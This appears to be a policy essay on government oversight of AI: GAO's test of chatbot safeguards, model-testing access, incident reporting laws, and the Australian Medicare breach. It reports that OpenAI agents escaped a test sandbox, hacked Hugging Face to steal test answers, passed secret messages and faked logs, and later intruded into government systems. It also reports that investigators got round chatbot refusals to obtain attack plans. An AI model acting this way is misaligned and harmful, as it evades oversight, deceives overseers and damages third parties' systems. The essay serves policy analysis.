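GAO, the US congressional audit office, tested AI products by posing as an ordinary customer. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to investigate how criminals or terrorists could misuse AI already on sale. After consulting experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They selected the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results.

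All four platforms produced a feasible attack plan, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Its investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

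GAO is concerned that the platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours, a task that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The test is good evidence that the safeguards of early 2026 did not stop a determined user. It is weaker evidence of how much the platforms help, because measuring that would require a comparison with people of similar skill who planned without them. It also can't show which company's safeguards are best, since each platform was tested on only one of the two scenarios.

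The main implication for fire, ambulance and police services is that they may get less warning, because an attacker who prepares faster has less time to make a mistake that a neighbour or shopkeeper notices. Responders also cannot assume that an attacker with no training will have a crude plan. Carey (2026), in *GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders*, an article for a fire service website, treats the results as a reason to review what crews train for. That seems right, and most of the training would be useful after any attack, whether or not AI helped plan it. However, the GAO investigators did not try to carry out an attack, so the results do not show whether the plans would work in practice.

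The audit was slow by industry standards. GAO ran the tests in the spring and did not release the report until 18 November. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans to devote one of its first hearings to the subject, according to Mascaro. In its reply, Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings.

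### Voluntary or compulsory access

The American argument for voluntary access is about competition. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recounts that Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June order over concerns that it could weaken the country's lead in AI. If a compulsory review delayed every American model by three months, foreign rivals would not face the same delay. Cooperation may also give testers more than a law would. Engineers who want the test to succeed will explain how the model works and prepare a version without safeguards, whereas a company under legal orders may supply only what the statute lists.

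One argument for mandatory testing is that companies can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. Careless developers also have the least reason to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme may mainly examine the companies that need it least. If testing were mandatory for every company, careful ones would not lose time to rivals that skipped it.

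If the White House was behind the difficulties of September 2026, a British law would not have prevented them. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it cannot make an American company defy its own government, and the company could launch later in Britain than elsewhere. The EU has more bargaining power because its market is much larger. GAO has shown that once a product is on sale, a government can learn a good deal about it without anyone's permission.

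Much of the disagreement is about government approval of releases rather than access to models, and a law could require access without requiring approval. Developers would have to give government testers their most capable models 30 days before release, but could then release them whatever the testers had found. Companies already test their models for some weeks before release, so the delay need not be long. Testers would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, and a government that wanted to stop a particular release would need some other legal authority.

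## Incident reporting and continuous monitoring

Tests before release cannot cover everything a model will do in use, so governments also need to learn of failures as they happen. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

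California already had a law requiring AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

### How a report becomes a warning

A reporting system needs a definition of an incident. The OECD defines one broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard", a category that includes near misses. If a chatbot tells a diabetic patient to skip insulin and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time, it is a hazard. California's definition is much narrower and would probably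 cover neither case.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that shape a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a risk must have materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. For example, an agency that wants to learn from mistakes may receive more reports if it allows anonymity, but it needs names if it wants to punish offenders.

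The recipient then has to classify the reports and pool them. Suppose three hospitals notice that an AI scheduling assistant has started dropping appointments. If one files the problem under staff error, another under software and the third under AI, analysts may miss the pattern. If all three record the model and its version, an analyst can trace the fault to last week's update, ask the supplier to reverse it and warn other hospitals.

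California requires too little information for that kind of analysis. Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The European code of practice for general-purpose models also requires the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Information about what worked is valuable because incident databases, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, classify failures by cause and harm rather than by remedy.

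### The duties in force in December 2026

METR (2026) compares the American state laws with the European code. The table adds the AI Act's separate duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and China's rules on cybersecurity incidents.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (start date under revision) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Confidential | Set by each member state |
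| EU code of practice, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Similar harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office | Confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary | $1 million per violation |
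| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Broadly as in California | Similar to California |
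| China, cybersecurity incident rules (since November 2025) | Serious cybersecurity incident, with or without AI | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities | No routine publication | Set by other laws |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027. The reporting duty for general-purpose models is firmer, because the Act obliges companies to report serious incidents without undue delay even if they decline to sign the code, as Meta did. For signatories, the deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

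The three state laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In California, smaller companies in this group must also report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's penalty and 72-hour deadline. It also shows that a developer there must report on a "reasonable belief", and so has less excuse to wait for its own investigation to end.

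These deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. They speed up reporting, but they do not make a company look for incidents or act on early signs of trouble. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the breach became public.

Asian governments have mostly relied on broader rules. China's rules apply to an AI agent that breaks into a power company but are poorly suited to a chatbot that harms a teenager. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the makers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents but sets no deadline for reporting each one. Australia's government learned of an AI agent's breach of a Medicare portal only months later and is considering a reporting duty.

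### What the laws have produced so far

Nobody outside government can say how many reports companies have filed in California. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The European AI Office also receives its reports in confidence.

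The Hugging Face breach shows how an incident can fall outside all three state laws, which define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the definition's four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

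Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the breach might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. In late August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but the state had announced its view of the threshold weeks earlier. A developer may need a full investigation to know whether it has to report, although the report is meant to tell the government that an investigation is needed.

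The state's emergency office replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a stolen password but less convincing for agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company, since the law was written to address larger events of the same kind.

OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state government recommended wider incident reporting, along with emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, 2026, press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so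 a bill that passes in 2027 would normally apply from 2028.

### Monitoring the news

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalists, researchers, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is one of two projects that collect this material systematically. It uses machine learning to search the news for harms and hazards and to group articles about the same event. Perset and colleagues present it as a way to spot weak signals of future threats. Software can process far more articles than a human team, but it may misread a story or count one event twice.

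Anyone can submit a published report of harm or near harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one, and they can recognise when two differently worded articles concern the same faulty product. However, which incidents the database includes depends on what contributors happen to read and how much time the editors have.

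Both projects therefore reflect what the media choose to cover. A deepfake of a celebrity makes headlines, but a benefits system that underpays 3,000 people by a few pounds a week may not. English-language coverage and well-known companies are probably overrepresented. News coverage can also be slow. Sewell Setzer's death became widely known only when his mother sued Character.AI eight months later. When OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, the company's role stayed hidden until Reuters reported it that September.

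Xavier draws on OECD research showing that media attention varies widely between types of AI harm and over time, and concludes that news can give early warning but is not a complete measure of harm. That seems right. A cluster of stories about a new voice-cloning trick is a good reason for a bank regulator to call the banks, but it is poor evidence that such fraud has risen by 40%.

### Why counts mislead

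The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harmful events that someone reports

In the invented example below, an agency receives 100 reports about AI agents in the first year and 200 in the second. A doubling of any one of the three factors could explain the increase.

| | Uses | Harmful uses | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
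|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if coverage doubled | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if risk doubled | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Incident reports can double from 100 to 200 for different reasons. If coverage doubled, so that twice the share of incidents was reported, the public is no worse off and the agency is better informed. If use doubled, there are twice as many victims, although each use is as safe as before, and the priority may be more help for them. If the risk per use doubled, something is wrong with the agents. These factors can also move in opposite directions: four times as much use at half the risk would also produce 200 reports, so an agency might restrict a product that had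 just become safer.

Something like the coverage effect occurred in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19, most of which had occurred in May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A chart of incidents by publication date would show a peak in the autumn, while one by date of occurrence would show it in early summer. The earlier peak might only mean that OpenAI had searched those months most thoroughly.

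An agency needs the number of uses to calculate an incident rate, and usually only the companies have that number. Lawmakers could require developers to state how many tasks their agents attempted each quarter, broken down by model. This would separate growth in use from the other two causes, though it would not reveal how many incidents go unreported.

A public body that runs its own AI system knows how often the system is used, and it can check for errors itself instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose a benefits office checks 200 randomly chosen chatbot conversations a week. If 2% of all conversations contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in the sample is under 2% (0.98²⁰⁰). If only 1 in 10,000 does, the chance of finding any is about 2%. Sampling therefore works well for common faults, but the office has to rely on reports from staff and the public to find rare ones. Xavier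 proposes that public bodies review incidents and near misses together on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months.

### Near misses and the aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

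The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports instead. Its analysts can contact a pilot for more information before removing all identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

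Airlines compete too, so competition alone does not rule out a similar scheme for AI. The TWA crash supports one because a company that keeps the lessons of a near miss to itself may leave its rivals exposed to the same danger. AI developers have different models, but they rent similar cloud computers and test agents in similar closed environments. Later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI's problem was not unique.

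Anonymity is harder to arrange for AI companies than for pilots, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, while hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States. Anyone in the industry would recognise the source of a report about 700 agents attacking an outside server, even with the name removed. California's anonymised summaries will have the same problem, especially if they cover only two or three incidents.

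Aviation and AI also differ in who holds the evidence. A pilot often knows first-hand what went wrong in the cockpit and can report it without asking the airline. The evidence of an AI near miss may be in millions of lines of company logs, and the engineer who finds it needs protection from an employer as well as from the state. California's special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who finds a faked log has weaker protection, which is limited to reports of suspected breaches of the law.

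NASA's role is the part most worth copying. An AI security institute could receive near-miss reports, check the technical details and warn other developers without passing names to regulators. Britain's institute already works with AI developers and cannot punish them. But a company that didn't report a near miss would seldom be found out, so a voluntary scheme would depend on companies expecting to learn something useful in return.

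### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain may add near-miss reporting to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. As first introduced, the bill would require an initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Narayan raised near-miss reporting in Parliament in October 2026, when it was one of several changes the government was considering to protect essential services against AI cyberattacks and loss of control.

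The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The secondary legislation will probably determine whether near misses must be reported, and by whom.

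Those regulations would need a workable definition of a reportable near miss. Suppose an AI agent at a water company tries to open the wrong valve and an operator cancels the command. Reporting every cancelled command would overwhelm the regulator with trivial cases. A sensible test might be whether a single remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. If the operator noticed the error by luck, the company would report the incident. If two automatic checks would have blocked the command anyway, the company would only keep a record.

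In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the bill's new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. A House of Lords committee thinks the bill does too little. In *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, Martin (2026) quotes the committee's demand that regulators get "sufficient resources and capacity" to enforce the rules. Smith's concern applies most to powers to test a company's systems. A duty on British water companies to report near misses would not require such powers, but it would tell the government little about failures inside an American laboratory.

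### Objections to wider reporting

Industry groups have resisted reporting duties for several years. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who complained that California's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' operational burdens. A California State Assembly analysis of another state bill, on AI in critical infrastructure, found that removing its incident reporting system seemed to have met the opponents' main concern.

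The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Lawyers can disagree over what terms such as "deceptive" and "loss of control" mean, as the Hugging Face case showed. It would be clearer to require a report after an observable event, such as a model gaining access to a system that its operator had not authorised it to enter. This would widen the reporting duty and make it easier to interpret.

Reports may also reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Keeping reports confidential largely addresses this risk, and California's officials must weigh trade secrets and security before sharing them. But withholding a report also prevents others from learning about the danger. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, because the federal government would have to deal with any threat to national security. A state could send the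 technical details to a few cleared agencies immediately and publish a general account once the developer had fixed the flaw.

Incident reports could seriously overload an emergency office with few AI specialists. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices the state still has to make. Arnold and Llerena suggest immediate notice only for the most severe cases and periodic reports for many others. In a crisis, a company could send a brief notice first and the full account later, which would also leave its engineers free to contain the damage. The public can also use California's reporting channel, but officials are not required to review those reports as they are with developers' reports. Hugging Face detected the breach days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, so it would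 be wise to require officials to review victims' reports as well.

The strongest objection to incident reporting is that it exposes companies to legal risk. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which might lead other companies to look less hard for their own failures. Voluntary reporting makes the problem worse, because companies that stay silent avoid the scrutiny that disclosure brings. Mandatory reporting removes that advantage only if companies must also monitor their agents and keep the logs, since they cannot report failures they have not recorded.

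Lawmakers could restrict the use of incident reports as evidence while still letting victims sue companies over their conduct. American law already bars litigants in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would give companies less reason to write uninformative reports. It would probably not reassure a company worried about its share price.

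## How a government handles an AI incident: the Australian Medicare breach

A report of an AI incident is only useful if someone in government reads it, checks it and passes it on. Australia has published an unusually detailed record of how its government handled one such report. On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They concern an OpenAI agent that broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct the events.

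### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. At around four or five in the morning on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia. Some accounts date this to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in California.

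The agent had found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in the Hugging Face case, but here it had given the agent an ordinary research task. The model was for internal use only and, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports, did not have the same safeguards as OpenAI's public products.

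OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or login details, deleted any data, or kept a way back in. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, although the agent opened both public and non-public files.

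The test file is worrying despite its small size, because an intruder who can write to a server may also be able to plant software on it. The agent also reached three other government systems in June, according to *Guardian* reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

### Where the 92 days went

The table uses Australian dates.

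| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking the weakness and securing the system | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
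| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the centre of government. OpenAI told nobody in government for the first 83 days, and for the first 54 it did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face breach in July. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

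The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response.

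A complete account is more useful than a partial one, but the weakness stayed open in the meantime. On 14 September, at least 33 days after OpenAI learned of the weakness, Services Australia started work on it. Anyone else who found it during that month could have used it.

Reporting deadlines in AI laws now include 72 hours and 15 days. Suppose Australia had had such a deadline, that it covered this breach and ran from 12 August, and that news still took nine days to get from the agency to the prime minister's office.

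| | OpenAI tells the government | Prime minister's office knows | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September (day 83) | 19 September (day 92) | – |
| 15-day deadline | 27 August (day 69) | 5 September (day 78) | 14 days |
| 72-hour deadline | 15 August (day 57) | 24 August (day 66) | 26 days |

The stricter deadline would have cut the total by 28% and the looser one by 15%. Both would help, especially when a server has an open weakness, but neither affects the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. If OpenAI had found it within a week and still waited 29 days to report it, the government would have heard by day 36, three weeks earlier than under the 72-hour rule. A duty to monitor agents during training could therefore have helped more than a duty to report. Such monitoring might catch events like the agent's failed attempt on the health institute, just before it turned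 to Medicare.

The calculation may slightly understate the time saved, because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and could have known about it a few days earlier. It also assumes that the report would go to the Australian government. California's law requires companies to report to a state office, so a company could comply fully without informing an Australian agency. Australia needs either its own rule or an agreement with the governments that receive the reports.

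### Nine days inside government

Once a warning arrives, a government has six tasks: intake, validation, escalation, containment, public notice and review. They need not happen in that order, and in Australia some overlapped.

Both OpenAI and Services Australia handled the notification badly. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public address for reporting security flaws at 2.42am on a Thursday. Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked that inbox once a day but did not see the message until 2.12pm on Friday, nearly 36 hours later, so Thursday's check apparently missed it. Albanese called both the lateness and the nature of the notification unacceptable. A company of OpenAI's size could have telephoned somebody, but a government cannot count on every developer to find the right person. A single staffed contact point for AI companies would be a cheap precaution.

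To validate the report, the team began sorting through OpenAI's message on Friday afternoon and started its first technical checks on Monday. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning that day. Analysts in the agency's security centre worked through the night, and by Tuesday the team had confirmed the weakness with the help of its penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. The checks took about a day, less than the time lost over the weekend, even though the security centre operates around the clock.

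Services Australia told the Signals Directorate through the usual cyber channel on the day it confirmed the weakness, but the news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute. Nearly half of the nine days therefore passed after staff knew the report was accurate. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

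One plausible explanation is that the email looked like an ordinary bug report. OpenAI described it as being about a "security vulnerability", and a flaw in a website full of non-sensitive statistics would normally be a low priority. But an AI agent had used the flaw without anyone telling it to, which would have interested the AI Safety Institute regardless of how sensitive the data was. An agency that escalates cases only according to the damage done will tend not to pass on reports like this.

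A better rule would also consider what caused the event. For instance, any credible report that an AI system had entered a government network without permission could go to the AI Safety Institute and the cyber coordinator on the same day, marked as unconfirmed. Some of these reports would be wrong. If an agency received 50 false reports a year and a specialist took two hours to dismiss each one, that would take 100 hours, which seems worthwhile to save more than a week in a real case. Ministers could get a daily summary, with immediate alerts only for reports that met a higher threshold.

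Containment was fairly simple because the agent's intrusion had ended months before, so nobody had to find a running system or make a company switch it off. Services Australia had to repair its server, and it sensibly began securing the system on the Monday, while staff were still checking the report. Investigators then looked for other affected systems with help from the Signals Directorate. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that by 29 September the government had also told departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. OpenAI's agents were not the only threat to such systems. In October, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and officials took several government websites offline to patch them.

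Albanese announced the breach from the United Nations in New York on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after OpenAI's email and five days after his office learned of it. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might go public before Canberra was ready. Waiting can be justified while a weakness is still open, because publicity attracts attackers. Once the system is secure, though, a delay mostly helps the government manage the news. Albanese's statement was a reasonable model for an early notice because he said what the agent had accessed, that officials did not believe it had reached personal information, and that investigators were still looking for other affected systems.

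### The review and the reforms

The government commissioned a "rapid review" when it announced the breach, and also formed a taskforce. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review was to determine whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and information-sharing arrangements were fit for an AI-related cyber incident. The reviewers had to consider how agencies should escalate incidents, what AI companies should have to tell the government, and whether existing offences and penalties were a sufficient deterrent.

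The department worked with the cyber coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies knew the events best, which helps explain why the work took less than seven weeks. But Services Australia was also helping to judge its own handling of the email.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the review's findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether that is a fair summary, or whether the reviewers criticised the four days between confirmation and escalation. Secrecy may well be justified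 for details of a weak server, but probably not for a general account of who told whom and when, much of which the government tabled two weeks later anyway.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several commit it only to considering something. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date. Albanese went further than the review on some points. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that he plans legally binding standards and a regulator to enforce them.

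| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security review of outdated government systems | Ordered in September |
| AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties | Announced, but needs legislation, which the government plans to introduce in 2027 |
| Independent evaluation of AI models, by the AI Safety Institute | Announced as part of the same plan |
| Compulsory rapid notice of incidents | Announced by Albanese; the review recommended only considering it |
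| Legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses | Option to explore |
| Criminal penalties for extreme breaches of the rules | Option to consider |
| New offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Option to consider |

Even the announced measures could change in parliament. The wording of the notification duty matters most for a future case like this one, because parliament has yet to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it, and whether the deadline is counted from the incident or from its discovery.

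Computer crime laws generally require that a person meant to gain access, or at least knew about it, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in. Under the proposed "failure to prevent" offence, the question would instead be whether the company took reasonable steps to stop the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued that nobody should be able to claim that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

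OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach. When a journalist asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". As the review describes it, the offence would apply to the company, so a conviction might well end in another fine.

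### Whether a minor breach justifies new powers

One can argue that the government is using a minor incident to extend its power. The agent is not known to have taken any personal data, and the portal held mostly dull statistics. The weakness was in the government's own server. No law required OpenAI to search its old records, and it reported what it found, though late and clumsily. The government could repair its servers and check its inbox more closely without creating a new crime or a new regulator for every frontier AI company. In Britain, Smith has raised a similar concern about ministers' proposed powers to inspect foreign AI firms.

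Albanese concedes that the direct effects were minor, but says that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". His point is a good one for reporting. OpenAI found the breach because it was reviewing past runs, and it might have taken just as long to find one in a more sensitive system if the agent had left no visible damage. If an agent had disrupted a hospital, staff would have noticed much sooner, but they might not have known that an AI company's training run was the cause, or whom to ask to stop it.

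The reply justifies some proposals more than others. A notification duty would have saved up to 26 days. Security controls during development would address the cause, since the agent was working without the usual safeguards. Independent evaluation might have made no difference, because the agent was running on an internal model, which a law requiring testing only before public release would not have covered.

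The threat of prosecution, like California's investigation of OpenAI, could discourage companies from looking for their own failures. The review's recommendation on protecting disclosures could reduce that risk. It is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information a company volunteers about a cyber incident. If parliament creates the offence, it would be wise to introduce those protections at the same time and to make clear that failing to look for incidents is no defence.

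OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the company as conceding that it had botched its response. Albanese called OpenAI constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public. Such goodwill is useful in an investigation, but it came after the 83 days.

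### Britain's plan for a faster incident

The British government's plan for AI agents, announced on 12 October, is meant for emergencies that are still under way. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Narayan told Parliament that officials must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The government intends to build a specialist capability for this work.

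Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the digital department are working on the plan. This should avoid one of Australia's problems, because the institute that understands AI agents is involved from the start. But the government has not said which body would take charge during an incident or when the plan will be ready. A separate AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, leads the wider AI programme and reports directly to the prime minister.

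Australia's reforms would mostly put duties on companies, while Britain's plan covers what officials do once they know about an incident. Even an excellent government response team would not have shortened the 83-day wait for OpenAI's email, and even under a strict notification law, a report could still take nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the centre of government.

The nine-day wait did little harm in Australia only because the breach was not ongoing. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a council reports at noon on a Friday that an AI agent is copying itself from the council's servers to those of other public bodies, and the number of infected servers doubles every six hours. If officials wait until noon on Monday to start checking, the number will have doubled 12 times, from one server to 4,096. A real agent would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable servers, but a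 three-day wait could clearly turn a local problem into a national one.

In such a case officials have to take some steps to contain the incident before they have validated the report. A duty officer should be able to disconnect a library catalogue for an hour on weak evidence, because doing so causes little harm if the report proves false. Disconnecting a hospital's records could endanger patients, so a more senior official should decide, on firmer evidence. Officials can sort their main systems beforehand by how much harm disconnection would cause, and record who may disconnect each one. Whether anyone could also order an AI company to stop the agent would depend on the government's legal powers.

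Public notice would also have to come earlier. A council that knows what the agent looks like on a network can search for it, even if nobody yet knows where it came from. The first warning could go privately to public bodies and cloud companies within an hour or so, and the public statement could follow once officials could give people useful instructions.

Britain could test the reporting part of its plan at almost no cost. The Cabinet Office could send a realistic but harmless warning about an AI agent to a department's public security inbox early on a Thursday morning, without telling the staff who monitor it, and measure how long the warning takes to reach the AI Security Institute.

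## Powers to restrict an AI system quickly

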